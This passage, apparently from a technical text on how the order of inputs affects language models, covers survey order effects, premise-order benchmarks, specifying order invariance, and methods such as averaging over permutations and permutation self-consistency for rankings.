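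Exchanging A and B leaves this expression unchanged, so the probability is the same in both orders. The probabilities of the individual answers can still depend on the order. For example, the probability of yes to B is p_B when B comes first and p_B + r(p_A − p_B) when it comes second.

Such a rule can closely match the shifts in Gallup's poll. With p_A = 0.50 for Clinton, p_B = 0.68 for Gore and r = 0.42, it predicts 57.6% for Clinton and 60.4% for Gore when each comes second, against the observed 57% and 60%. It also predicts that the same share of people will answer the two questions differently in either order, but it puts that share at 29%, when the observed share is about 22%. The rule further implies that the shifts should be proportional to the difference between the two questions' first-position ratings, but Wang and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.04 across a larger set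 of surveys. A rule can therefore satisfy the QQ equality and closely match the shifts in one poll without describing how people answer.

### The QQ equality in a language model

Kang tested the equality on Qwen3-4B using 18 pairs of questions. Ten came from historical surveys, three were versions of those with the names changed, and five were new. The test required the two answers in a pair to differ from each other equally often in both question orders, to within 2 percentage points.

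The protocol takes six runs per pair of questions. One run gives the probabilities of the answers to A when A is asked first. In two more, the conversation already contains a yes or a no to A, and the model answers B. The other three runs do the same with B first. The joint probability of two answers is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. When the tester can see the model's probabilities, six runs are enough to show any violation of the QQ equality, which makes it a 6-safety property in the terms used earlier for requirements that compare runs. For the 13 pairs with lettered options, Kang repeated the runs with the letters swapped and averaged the results.

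Thirteen of the 18 pairs violated the equality, some of them by more than 70 points. This doesn't show that the model and people arrive at their answers differently, because the model's answers were saturated in 17 of the 18 pairs. Kang calls a pair saturated if the model gives one answer a probability above 99% in more than half of the runs. If all the probabilities are close to 0 or 1, the two answers nearly always differ or nearly always match, so the disagreement rate can't be near 22% in both orders, as it was in the Clinton and Gore poll. The two sides of the equality can then only be almost equal or almost 100 points apart.

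Saturated answers can also satisfy the equality trivially. For one pair of questions, the averaged probabilities were 39% for two yeses and 61% for two noes when A came first, and 100% for two noes when B came first. The order changed the probability of yes by 39 points on both questions, but the equality held because the two answers always matched in both orders.

Swapping the letters made a large difference. For one pair taken from a 1997 survey, the disagreement rate was 56 points lower when A came first with one assignment of letters and 92 points higher with the other. The average, 18 points higher, is far from both results. For four of the 13 lettered pairs, one assignment satisfied the equality and the other violated it. Telling the model to answer as a survey respondent of the time didn't help either, as seven of the eight pairs Kang tried this way remained saturated.

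Kang concludes that researchers should check whether a model's probabilities are spread out enough before treating them as survey responses. The test covers only one small model, so it doesn't establish that language models in general give saturated answers.

### What a human-like shift would show

Even if a model favoured early options as much as people do, the cause could be different, as the repetition rule shows for question order. Krosnick and Alwin attribute the human effect to people who stop weighing options once they find an acceptable one. In a transformer, a preference for the letter A, the causal mask or the position encoding could produce the same pattern.

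The evidence from 2023 is against a shared cause for order effects in people and models, at least in the models tested. If people favour the top of a printed list because they start reading there, they should still favour the top when the labels move, but the census study found that models kept favouring the letter A. Reversal should also affect people most when they are unsure, whereas the two smaller base versions of Llama 2 changed most on the questions where their answers were most concentrated on one option. None of the studies in this section tested the strongest models of 2026, which may behave differently.

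How closely a model matches the distribution of human answers also isn't enough to predict how it will react when the questions change. Tjuatja and colleagues scored how closely each model's answers to the original questions matched those of Americans. The two versions of GPT-3.5 had almost the same score but reacted very differently to changes in the questions.

The same caution applies to other survey methods. Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, asked people and 11 open models to rate the same short descriptions of hypothetical people, such as job applicants. They varied the descriptions at random to measure the effect of each attribute. Such descriptions help hide a study's purpose, so people are less likely to give the answer that sounds most acceptable. The study also showed the models each rating scale in both directions because of position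 bias.

The models reproduced only some of the human biases and reversed others. German respondents, for example, felt more distant from Muslims, while some models rated non-religious people lower than Muslims. Weeber and colleagues suspect that naming a disadvantaged group triggers socially acceptable responses that the models learned in training. To find out whether reversing a scale will change people's answers, pollsters therefore still need to run a split ballot with people.

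## When order carries meaning: "none of the above", rating scales and premises

Order should be irrelevant only for items judged to be exchangeable. If the order carries information, a model that ignores it will give wrong answers, and a shuffle test will count correct behaviour as a fault. Benchmarks and real prompts often mix exchangeable and ordered items, sometimes within one question, so testers need a way to tell them apart.

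### Options that refer to other options

Yoon, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *RoToR*, point out that MMLU contains options such as "none of the above", which can't move freely. Suppose a question asks for the capital of Australia and offers Sydney, Canberra, Perth and "none of the above", in that order. If a shuffle moves the last option to second place, "above" covers only Sydney, so both "none of the above" and Canberra are defensible answers. Only the three cities can safely change places, which leaves 6 of the 24 orderings.

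The option "Both A and C" also depends on the letters. Suppose a question asks which numbers are prime and offers A. 2, B. 9, C. 11 and D. "Both A and C". The right answer is D, but swapping the first two options puts 9 at A and makes D false. "Both A and C" is true only when 2 and 11 are at A and C, in either order. The other two options can also go in either order, so only 4 of the 24 orderings keep the right answer.

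Rewording the options removes the problem. "Both 2 and 11" and "none of the other options" mean the same thing in any position. Alzahrani and colleagues edited such questions by hand before shuffling them. A study that shuffles MMLU without this step will mark a model wrong on some questions because the shuffle changed the right answer.

### Scales, notes and search results

A five-point rating scale has 120 orderings, but only the original and its reverse keep every step next to its neighbours. Someone who agrees with a statement can find "agree" anywhere in a list, but many scales use vaguer words. On a scale that runs "never, occasionally, sometimes, often, always", readers can tell from the order that "occasionally" means less than "sometimes". Reversing the scale keeps this information, but shuffling it forces readers to guess, and two readers may guess differently.

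Changing the order of notes in a file can change the correct answer. Suppose a prompt contains two undated notes, "The meeting is at 3" and "The meeting is at 4", from a file that lists the oldest note first. The correct answer to "When is the meeting?" is 4. If the notes are swapped, it is 3, so a model that ignores their order must get one of the two cases wrong. If each note is dated, the correct answer no longer depends on their order in the prompt.

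*Knowledge Is Not Static* (2026) offers a storm example as proof that retrieval has to preserve order for some questions. In the report from time T-96 the storm is a weak tropical depression, at T-48 it has strengthened and may hit a port, and at T-12 the port restricts ships. The paper argues that these reports support the restriction when they appear in sequence but make it look premature in reverse. Retrieval does have to preserve order for some questions. The example would prove this if the reports had no times, but each one states its time, so a careful reader can sort them.

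Search results usually arrive sorted by estimated relevance, so a document's position is evidence of its relevance. Suppose a search engine puts the one relevant document first for 40% of queries, and in each of the other nine positions for 6.7%. If the first and fifth documents look equally likely to be relevant from their text alone, and the text of the others rules them out, then the first is six times as likely as the fifth to be relevant, with a probability of 86%. A reranker that ignores order would give each of the two 50%.

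If someone shuffles the results before building the prompt, a document's position carries no information, but a model can't distinguish a shuffled list from a sorted one unless the prompt includes an explanation of how the list was made. Writing the search engine's score beside each document solves this, just as adding dates does for notes. The information is then in the text of each item, so the items are exchangeable.

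### Reordering the premises of a problem

Logic and arithmetic problems are harder to classify. *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2024) uses logic problems written with made-up words. Each has facts such as "Alice is duve", rules such as "If duve, then dax", and a conclusion to prove. The conclusion always followed, and an answer counted as correct only if every step of the proof was valid. Reordering the rules doesn't change the conclusion or the possible proofs.

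They put the rules in five different orders and measured each order by its Kendall's τ with the order in which a proof uses the rules, where 1 means the same order and −1 the exact reverse. They used 200 problems for each proof length from 4 to 12 rules and added 0, 5 or 10 irrelevant rules, which made 27,000 prompts in total. The table shows accuracy on 12-rule proofs without irrelevant rules.

| Accuracy, % | τ = 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
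|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.5 | 76.0 | 82.0 | 84.5 | 84.0 |
| PaLM 2-L | 88.0 | 74.5 | 65.5 | 59.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All four models did best when the rules were listed in the order the proof used them. The most common error was inventing a fact. Chen and colleagues explain that the models tended to apply the rules in the order listed, and when the next rule did not yet apply, they sometimes made up the fact it needed.

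For arithmetic, the R-GSM benchmark uses 220 school word problems of at least five sentences. The last sentence of each problem was kept in place, the others were reordered, and the answer was checked by hand to make sure it hadn't changed. The benchmark excludes problems in which no other order preserves the answer, such as those that describe events in sequence. Accuracy fell on the reordered problems from 94.1% to 85.0% for GPT-4-turbo and from 67.3% to 51.8% for GPT-3.5-turbo.

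These drops overstate the effect of a random reordering. A program helped the annotators by trying orderings until a model failed, and they could use that ordering if it preserved the answer. The percentages imply that GPT-4-turbo failed on 21 reordered problems whose originals it had solved, and solved only one whose original it had failed. With random reordering, it would probably have solved more of the problems it had originally failed.

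Some of the rewritten problems are also harder to understand. In one, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in 20-dollar bills, and "after getting home" he spends half of the remaining bills, triples his money and changes it into 5-dollar bills. The fact that he lost 10 bills on the way home comes only after this. The right answer is 240, because he got home with 40 bills, spent 20 and tripled the remaining $400 to $1,200. All four models got this version wrong. One subtracted the 10 bills at the end and answered 290. Chen and colleagues attribute 45% of GPT-4-turbo's failures on the rewritten problems to overlooking the order of events.

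### A fault, or a harder problem?

Speakers use order to convey things they don't say outright. "She got married and had a child" suggests a different sequence from "She had a child and got married", though both report the same two events. The philosopher Paul Grice counted orderliness among the norms people expect each other to follow in conversation. Order can also signal importance, as when a customer lists the worst of three complaints first. That matters to an assistant deciding which complaint to handle first, but not to one counting them, so whether items are exchangeable depends on the question as well as the list.

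Models learn from text that follows these conventions, so they are usually right to assume that an earlier sentence describes an earlier event. In the Thomas problem, that assumption is wrong because the words "while getting home" override it. The error is arguably the fault of both the model and the writer. The convention doesn't apply to a list of rules such as "If duve, then dax", where nothing happens before anything else.

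People also find some orders easier. Chen and colleagues cite experiments in which people preferred premises that let them draw a conclusion as they read. In another experiment, order mattered to people for modus tollens (if P then Q; not Q; so not P) but not for modus ponens (if P then Q; P; so Q). The problems Chen and colleagues gave to models use only modus ponens, and they conclude that models are much more sensitive to order than people. But the experiment on people varied the order of one rule and one fact, and combining those is far simpler than finding the next step among 12 shuffled rules. A fair comparison would give people the same problems in both orders.

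The evidence is mixed on whether the same premise orders hurt most models, as they should if order affected models by making problems harder in general. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives some support for a shared effect. Reversing the premises significantly reduced fallacies in most of the models it tested, as it often does in people. But in Chen and colleagues' table, the exact reverse of the proof order was PaLM 2-L's worst arrangement and one of GPT-4-turbo's better ones. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) also found differences between models when it tested inferences from generalisations that allow exceptions. On one type of inference, putting the specific premise first raised Code Llama 13B's score from 0% to about 80% but lowered GPT-4 Turbo's.

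Difficulty can explain why a model's accuracy falls, but the requirement still holds, because two different answers can't both be right. The comparison with people is relevant instead to whether replacing a person with the model would make errors more or less frequent.

### Premise order in newer models

Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, tested four open models that reason at length before answering. Each problem was a list of constraints, such as "either Ann is on the blue team or Bob is on the red team", and the model had to say whether all of them could hold at once. Shuffling the constraints significantly changed performance in all four families of problems. In one family it helped, possibly because adjacent related constraints had led the models to settle too early on a wrong pattern. In another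 family, moving a single important constraint through the list made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that the models often restated the constraints as an unordered set before solving them.

*RiddleBench* (2025) reports that shuffling the sentences of a puzzle lowered the accuracy of QwQ 32B, another open reasoning model, from 42.5% to 35.8% on family relationships and from 17.7% to 14.0% on seating arrangements. Shuffling can change a puzzle if a word such as "he" refers to the sentence before, so this result depends on how reliably the shuffled puzzles were checked to have the same answers.

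The most recent evidence comes from *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026). Its problems describe a queue of n people through n − 1 comparisons, such as "Amy is in front of Bob", and ask whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. For the GPT models, reshuffling the comparisons changed accuracy by at most 1.4 points. Also rewriting all the comparisons ("Bob is behind Amy") lowered accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 for GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning.

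The original prompts already listed the comparisons in random order, so this test compared one shuffle with another, whereas Chen and colleagues compared shuffled rules with rules in proof order. Two random shuffles should give about the same average accuracy even for a very sensitive model, so the 1.4-point difference doesn't show that premise order has stopped mattering. It also doesn't show how many individual answers changed.

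The answers became much more consistent with more reasoning. Jiang and Zhai ran GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort on queues of 4 to 1,024 people. The rewritten prompts stated some comparisons the other way round and reshuffled the list.

| Reasoning effort | Accuracy: original, % | Accuracy: rewritten, % | Same answer to both, % | Reasoning tokens: original / rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
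| None | 77.1 | 82.6 | 79.2 | 0 / 0 |
| Low | 97.7 | 96.9 | 96.0 | 1,014 / 1,545 |
| Medium | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.4 | 1,641 / 2,718 |
| High | 99.9 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 2,052 / 3,455 |

At high effort, the model used 68% more reasoning tokens on the rewritten prompts and was almost as accurate as on the originals. This fits the view that awkward presentation makes a problem harder but that a model can overcome this with more computation. But on queues of 2,048 people, accuracy at high effort was 94.0% on the original prompts and 65.0% on the rewritten ones, although these longer prompts also differed in how they presented the comparisons.

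The task is easier than its length suggests, because the question always concerns the two ends of the queue and a single comparison is enough to answer it. If the text says that Amy, one of the two, is in front of anyone, she must be at the front. So the task is more a test of finding and reading one sentence among many than of following a long chain.

A model's internal representations can also change with the order of its input even when its answer stays the same. Tao (2026), in *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, gave 16 small models problems such as finding G(F(3)) from the rules F(3) = 7 and G(7) = −2, along with some irrelevant rules, and presented each problem in 50 orders. For each model, Tao measured the distance between the average internal vectors for different orders, relative to how much the vectors varied between problems within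 one order.

The more accurate models separated the orders more clearly, with rank correlations of 0.86, 0.73 and 0.62 in three versions of the task. After adjusting for model size, the correlation in the hardest version was no longer significant. These results suggest that a model can solve reordered problems without first erasing their order, so a network that can't register order at all meets a stricter condition than giving the same answer for every order. The correlations don't show that tracking order helps.

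### A specification in three choices

A requirement about order can be written as three choices:

1. which items are exchangeable, with everything else in the prompt held fixed;
2. which reorderings G to allow, such as all of them, reversal only, or all that leave certain items in place;
3. the relation R that the two outputs must satisfy.

For every list x and every π in G, the pair (f(x), f(πx)) must satisfy R. Permutation invariance is the special case where G contains every permutation and R is equality. For a deterministic model, any requirement of this form is a 2-safety property.

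The relation can also require the outputs to differ. For the two undated notes about a meeting, a model that gives the same answer before and after the swap violates the specification. Simulated survey respondents should not be required to give equal answers either, because people's answers shift when a scale is reversed, and a faithful simulation would reproduce that shift.

| Case | Exchangeable items | Allowed reorderings | Relation between outputs |
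|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary exam question, 4 options | all options | all 24 | same option text |
| With "none of the above" | the other three options | the 6 that keep it last | same option text |
| With "both A and C" | all options | 4, or all 24 after rewording | same option text |
| Five-point scale, model as grader | the five steps | reversal only | same step |
| Five-point scale, simulated respondents | the five steps | reversal only | same shift as in people |
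| Dated notes | all notes | all | same answer |
| Undated notes | notes on different subjects | those that keep notes on one subject in sequence | same answer |
| Sorted search results | none, or all if each shows its score | none, or all | same ranking |
| Rules of a logic problem | all rules | all | same verdict, with a valid proof |
| Arithmetic word problem | sentences before the question | those that leave the answer unchanged | same number |

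An annotator can decide whether to allow a reordering by asking whether it would change the right answer. The safest way to check is to solve the reordered version without seeing the original, then compare the answers. If two annotators disagree about the new version, it is ambiguous and the tester should drop it. This check distinguishes a changed problem from a harder one, since an annotator may take longer to solve shuffled rules but will still reach the same conclusion. For search results, the annotator also has to know how the list was made. Rating scales may have no right answer, so the annotator asks instead whether a reader would understand each step in the same way.

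Cheng, Zhang and Qiu (2026), in *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, apply this rule to models that read images and text. They split each input into a fixed beginning, exchangeable units and a fixed end, and test a reordering only if the expected answer stays the same. Each question therefore has its own set of valid orderings. On one benchmark, 107 questions with four options and 84 with two give 107 × 24 + 84 × 2 = 2,736 prompts.

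When Cheng and colleagues removed the option letters, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave the same answer in every valid ordering on 61.3% of these questions. This score depends partly on the number of valid orderings, because fewer orderings give a model fewer chances to change its answer. The same model will look more consistent on a benchmark with more restricted questions. Consistency scores are therefore comparable only when the sets of valid orderings are the same.

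### Selective Routing

Yoon and colleagues propose a system for benchmarks that mix exchangeable and ordered options. It runs an ordinary model alongside RoToR, a version of the same model that takes its position numbers from a fixed sorting of the options. Selective Routing then picks one of the two answers.

1. Run both models on the question and note each one's highest probability for any answer letter.
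2. Add a bonus α to the ordinary model's probability.
3. Return the ordinary model's answer if its total is higher, and RoToR's answer otherwise.

Yoon and colleagues tried values of α from −0.5 to 0.5 on separate validation questions and chose 0.2. The table gives MMLU accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Accuracy, % | Original order | Reversed | Average of the 23 other orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 68.3 | 64.8 | 65.5 |
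| RoToR alone | 63.2 | 62.6 | 62.8 |
| Selective Routing | 68.5 | 65.1 | 65.7 |
| At least one of the two models right | 75.0 | 71.9 | 72.7 |

Selective Routing improves on the ordinary model by only 0.2 points on average, and by 0.0 and 0.2 points for two Qwen models. The last row gives the score for always choosing the better of the two answers, and most of that possible gain remains unused.

The routed system is not invariant, because the ordinary model's answer and confidence both depend on the order. Suppose α = 0.2 and RoToR picks Paris with a probability of 0.6 in every order. In one order the ordinary model picks Paris with a probability of 0.5, which the bonus raises to 0.7, so the system answers Paris. In another order it picks Budapest with a probability of 0.55, which the bonus raises to 0.75, so the system answers Budapest. With this α, the system always uses the ordinary model's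 answer when its probability is above 0.8, even if that answer depends on the order.

The accuracy figures are consistent with this. Accuracy is 2.8 points lower in the other orders than in the original, both for the routed system and for the ordinary model. Yoon and colleagues nevertheless report that shuffling has no statistically significant effect on their method. Their test pools three MMLU results for Selective Routing with six results for RoToR alone on a different task, where shuffling lowered scores by at most 0.3 points. On MMLU alone, the average loss over three models is 1.73 points with routing and 1.77 without.

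Confidence is also a poor signal of whether order matters, since a model can be confident about an exchangeable question and unsure about one with "none of the above". A router could instead check the wording, sending a question to the ordinary model if any option contains "above" or names another option's letter, and to the invariant model otherwise. This choice depends only on which options are present, so it would be the same for every ordering, and every exchangeable question would go to the invariant model.

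The answers to those questions would then be as stable as the invariant model. RoToR's accuracy changes slightly between orders (63.2% and 62.6%), partly because the options in the MMLU prompts are labelled with letters. Accuracy would fall by most of the gap between the two models, which averages 2.7 points over the 23 reorderings and is 5.1 points in the original order.

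## Averaging a model's answers over many orderings

A developer who knows which items are exchangeable can make a model's answer independent of their order without changing the model. The developer runs the model on every ordering and combines the results, so the same set of runs produces the reply whichever ordering the user sends. Mathematicians call this symmetrizing. For a list x of n items, the symmetrized model gives the text y the probability

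p̄(y | x) = (1/n!) × Σ p(y | σx),

where the sum runs over all n! permutations σ. As before, the developer first translates letters back into options, so if Paris stands at B in one ordering and at C in another, the average combines the probability of B from one run with the probability of C from the other. Averaging the letters themselves would leave only the model's preference for certain letters.

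The averaged prediction p̄ is invariant to input order. For any permutation π, p̄(y | πx) is the average of p(y | σπx) over all permutations σ. As σ runs through all the permutations, σπ also takes each value exactly once, so the averages for πx and x have the same terms in a different order.

This proof assumes nothing about the model, and it also holds for any other rule that ignores which ordering produced which result, such as a majority vote with a fixed way of breaking ties. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) mentions taking the largest value as another option.

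### Averaging protects log loss but not accuracy

Log loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 in one ordering and 0.3 in the other. Its losses are 0.11 and 1.20, which average 0.65. The symmetrized model averages the two probabilities to get 0.6, for a loss of 0.51.

The averaged model's loss is never higher than the mean loss over the orderings, because −log p is convex. Its value at the average of several probabilities is at most the average of its values at those probabilities. The two losses are equal only if the right answer has the same probability in every ordering. A single ordering can still have a lower loss than the averaged model, as with the loss of 0.11.

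The difference between the two losses measures how much order sensitivity raises the loss, and it can be small. *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5 7B on 1,200 MMLU questions, with eight solved examples in each prompt. Averaging over 16 orders of the examples lowered log loss from 0.7235 to 0.7212. The paper reports this drop as highly significant, but convexity rules out an increase on any question, so only the size of the drop is informative. Accuracy rose from 69.9% to 70.1%, which was not significant. Of the 359 questions the averaged model got wrong, 319 were wrong in all 16 orders, so averaging could do little to improve accuracy.

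Chlon, Karim and Awada (2025), in *Predictable Compression Failures*, found larger differences when they reordered 3 to 60 passages of evidence for yes-or-no questions. Averaging over 16 orders lowered the loss by 0.104 for Qwen2 7B and by 0.0098 for Llama 3.1 8B. However, they computed the loss for the answer the model preferred in the original order, not for the correct answer, so these figures show how much the model's probabilities depend on order rather than how much averaging improves its predictions.

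Averaging a model's probabilities over orderings can lower its accuracy or raise it. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question about three documents under three orderings, and assigns probabilities of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.1 to the right answer. The average is 0.37, so the averaged model answers wrongly, although two of the three runs were right and a majority vote would be too. If the probabilities are instead 0.49, 0.49 and 0.9, the average of 0.63 gives the right answer and the vote gives the wrong one.

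Voting can lower accuracy too. If a model is right in 40% of the orderings of every yes-or-no question, a single run in a random order scores 40% on average, and a majority vote over all orderings scores 0%. But voting needs only the model's answers, so it can be used when a company sells access to a model without showing its probabilities. The tie rule for judges is a vote over two orderings.

A vote also discards information when a model keeps choosing the same letter. *Bits or permutations?* (Khan, L and Misri, 2026) gives the example of a question about what to have at home during a power failure. A compressed version of Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, answered "A" in all four rotations of the options, so each option received one vote. The averaged probabilities still favoured the right option, by 0.38 to 0.24. The example shows how averaging can help, but it can't show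 how often, because the researchers' selection rule required the average to be right.

A third rule multiplies each answer's probabilities across the n orderings, takes the nth root, and rescales the results to add up to one. This is equivalent to averaging the logarithms. The rule has the same log-loss guarantee, because the right answer's loss before rescaling equals the mean loss, and rescaling can only raise its probability, since the unscaled values add up to at most one. If there are two possible answers and two orderings give the right one probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the rule gives it 0.66. But one confident mistake can outweigh the other runs. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001, the rule gives 0.09, while the ordinary average is 0.45.

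### Rotations and reversals

Averaging over every ordering takes 24 runs for four options, 120 for five and 3,628,800 for ten. The runs can happen in parallel, so the user need not wait longer, but the developer pays for all of them. *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks* (2025) lists smaller sets of orderings that researchers use instead: the original order and its reverse, the n rotations, and random samples.

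The proof of invariance also works for a smaller set of permutations if applying any two of them in a row always gives a member of the set. Rotations meet this condition, so an average over the n rotations is the same whichever rotation the user sends. The average can still change under other permutations. With four options, the 24 orderings form six groups of four rotations, and the average can differ between groups. An ordering and its reverse are always in different groups, so reversing the options can change the average.

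Khan and colleagues measured how much order sensitivity remains after averaging over rotations. They tested two small Qwen3 models on 1,200 questions from four benchmarks, and compared the average over the four rotations of the original order with the average over the four rotations of the reversed order.

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, one ordering | 49.4% | 67.4% |
| Accuracy, average of 4 rotations | 54.8% | 71.2% |
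| Answers that differ between two single orderings | 41.6% | 27.7% |
| Answers that differ between the two averages | 19.3% | 15.3% |

Averaging over rotations of the options improved accuracy and roughly halved the number of answers that changed, but reversing the options still changed between one in seven and one in five answers. Larger models may change fewer answers.

Rotations are a natural choice because they put every option at every letter once. Zheng and colleagues found that, for n options, other sets of n orderings with this property reduced selection bias about equally well. Samanta and colleagues prove that averaging over rotations cancels position bias exactly if the bias is additive, meaning that the model adds a fixed amount to the probability of whatever option is at each position. These amounts add up to zero because the probabilities always add up to one, so they cancel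 when each option receives every amount once. With five options, rotations take five runs, while using every ordering takes 120.

The additive assumption can't hold for a confident model. If position A added 0.1, an option that should get 0.95 would get a probability of 1.05 there. PriDe assumes instead that the model multiplies its belief in an option by its preference for the letter, in which case averaging logarithms and rescaling corrects the bias exactly. In the earlier example, option X should have got 0.6 but got 0.78 at A and 0.39 at B. The ordinary average is 0.58, while averaging logarithms and rescaling gives 0.6. Neither assumption covers effects that are specific to one question, which Zong and colleagues found to be most of the problem.

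Combining an ordering with its reverse takes only two runs. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested this on 41 open models and 12 benchmarks by multiplying each option's probabilities in the two orderings. This removed about a third of the answer flips between rotations, while a PriDe-like correction for letter preferences removed almost none. However, the two methods narrowed the accuracy spread by similar amounts. Some of the gain in stability came from questions where the model settled on the same wrong option, so a lower flip rate alone does not show that the answers are better.

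### Random samples of orderings

For ten options or twenty documents, a developer can average over m random orderings. The probability of an answer under ordering σ is p̄ + r(σ), where p̄ is the average over all orderings and r(σ) is the deviation caused by σ. Every sample includes the same p̄, and the deviations average to zero over all orderings, so they tend to cancel in a large sample. *Data Augmentation* (2026) proves more generally that random averaging preserves the invariant part of a function exactly and shrinks the rest as the sample grows.

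If the probability a model gives an answer has standard deviation s across orderings, the average over m independently sampled orderings has a standard error of s/√m, so halving the error takes four times as many runs. For example, if s = 0.2 and the full average gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question a probability of 0.55, it takes 16 runs to reduce the standard error to 0.05, the gap between 0.55 and 0.5.

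| Random orderings, m | Standard error | Chance that the sample average is wrong | Chance that two samples disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.05 | 16% | 27% |
| 64 | 0.025 | 2% | 4% |

The last column is the flip rate when a user sends the same question twice with new random orderings each time, calculated with the normal approximation. The flip rate never reaches zero for a finite m, so random sampling guarantees invariance only as m goes to infinity. Sampling orderings without replacement shrinks the error faster and eliminates it once every ordering is included, but this helps little when there are millions of orderings.

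The formula doesn't contain n, so a long list needs no more samples than a short one with the same s. But s may grow with the length of the list. Chlon and colleagues report that in their tests with evidence passages, the average deviation grows with the logarithm of the number of passages. The printed slope for Qwen2 7B, 0.377 per unit of log n, can't be on the probability scale, because between 3 and 60 passages it would add 1.13 to a deviation that can never exceed 0.5.

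Adding runs only where two orderings disagree would miss many unstable questions, meaning those whose answers change with the ordering. Du tested this idea on ranked lists. In tests of a small decision model, Khan and L measured how many unstable questions a few random orderings would reveal. Two orderings revealed 56% of the unstable questions with five options and 48% of those with 12. Four revealed 92% and 82%. The true shares are probably lower, because Khan and L tried at most six orderings per question and so missed some unstable ones.

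### Permutation self-consistency for rankings

When the model returns a ranking, a developer can't simply average probabilities. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Found in the Middle*, propose a method called permutation self-consistency:

1. Shuffle the list m times and have the model rank each shuffled copy.
2. Measure how far any candidate ranking is from each of the m results by the Kendall tau distance, which is the number of pairs the two rankings put in opposite orders.
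3. Return the ranking with the smallest total distance.

Suppose the correct ranking of three passages is A, B, C, but the model ranks the passage listed first in the prompt one place too high, unless it belongs at the top. The model returns A, C, B for the prompt order C, A, B; it returns B, A, C for B, C, A; and it returns A, B, C for A, C, B. The table gives the distance from each possible ranking to these three results.

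| Candidate ranking | To A, C, B | To B, A, C | To A, B, C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| B, C, A | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| C, B, A | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |

The method returns the correct ranking, although two of the three results were wrong. It also needs a fixed rule for breaking ties. For example, a model that only repeated the input order over the three rotations would return ABC, BCA and CAB, and each of these has a total distance of 4.

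Tang and colleagues prove that the method finds the true ranking as the number of samples m grows, if each sample orders some random group of items correctly and the rest at random. Each sample is then more likely than not to order any given pair correctly. If that probability is 1/2 + δ, the chance that most of the m samples get the pair wrong is at most exp(−2mδ²). When the majority is right on every pair, the true ranking has the smallest total distance to the samples.

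For ten items, which have 45 pairs, this bound gives a 95% chance of the correct ranking after about 340 samples if the model orders each pair correctly 60% of the time, or 38 samples if it does so 80% of the time. The assumption excludes mistakes that persist in every order. If the model ranks a worse passage above a better one wherever it appears, averaging over shuffled orders makes that error more consistent.

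The experiments used m = 20 shuffles and models from 2023, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. When the models sorted ten arithmetic expressions by value, the correlation with the correct order (100 is perfect) rose from 64.0 to 75.2 for GPT-3.5 and from 83.5 to 89.6 for GPT-4. On web search, GPT-4 ranked 20 passages from a strong first-stage system in one prompt, and its nDCG@10 rose from 73.2 to 76.9 on one set of queries and from 72.0 to 78.5 on another. The method did not help RankVicuna on passages from the same first-stage system, perhaps because its developers had already trained it on shuffled lists. On average, five shuffles gave 67% of the improvement that 20 gave.

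Later methods save runs by splitting the list or stopping early. *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking* (2025) had GPT-4o score 90 legal passages in 15 rounds. With one passage per prompt, this took 1,350 runs, and repeating the scoring raised nDCG@10 from 44.9 to 46.8. With the passages in batches, it took 45 runs, and repetition raised nDCG@10 from 43.8 to 51.3. Repetition probably helped the batches more because it could average out the influence of neighbouring passages, which is absent when a passage is scored alone.

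*Sift or Get Off the PoC* (Gross, 2025) presents SiftRank, which ranks items in random batches of about ten, reshuffles them for each new round, and averages each item's position over the rounds. When the ranking or the gap between strong and weak items stays the same for five rounds, SiftRank stops or continues with only the strong items. In an example with 536 internet domain endings, the first stage took 5 rounds of 53 batches, or 265 runs, instead of the 1,060 that 20 rounds would take. Gross also used SiftRank to find which of 2,197 functions changed by a software update fixed a security flaw, which took 99 seconds and cost $0.82.

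A stable running average is an imperfect signal to stop, because the average settles whether or not it is correct. After ten rounds, for example, one more batch of ten items changes an item's average rank by less than one place.

### Sorting the items first

Canonical ordering gives exact invariance with a single run. The developer sorts the items by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order, before putting them in the prompt. Every ordering of the same items therefore produces the same prompt. RoToR also uses sorting, but only to assign position numbers.

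Sorting leaves the model's position bias in place and makes it consistently favor particular items. Suppose a recommender chooses among four equally good products, and picks the first one in the prompt 55% of the time and each of the others 15%. If the platform shuffles the list for each customer, every product gets 25% of the recommendations. If the platform sorts by name, the product that comes first alphabetically gets 55%, and sellers have a reason to choose names that start with "A".

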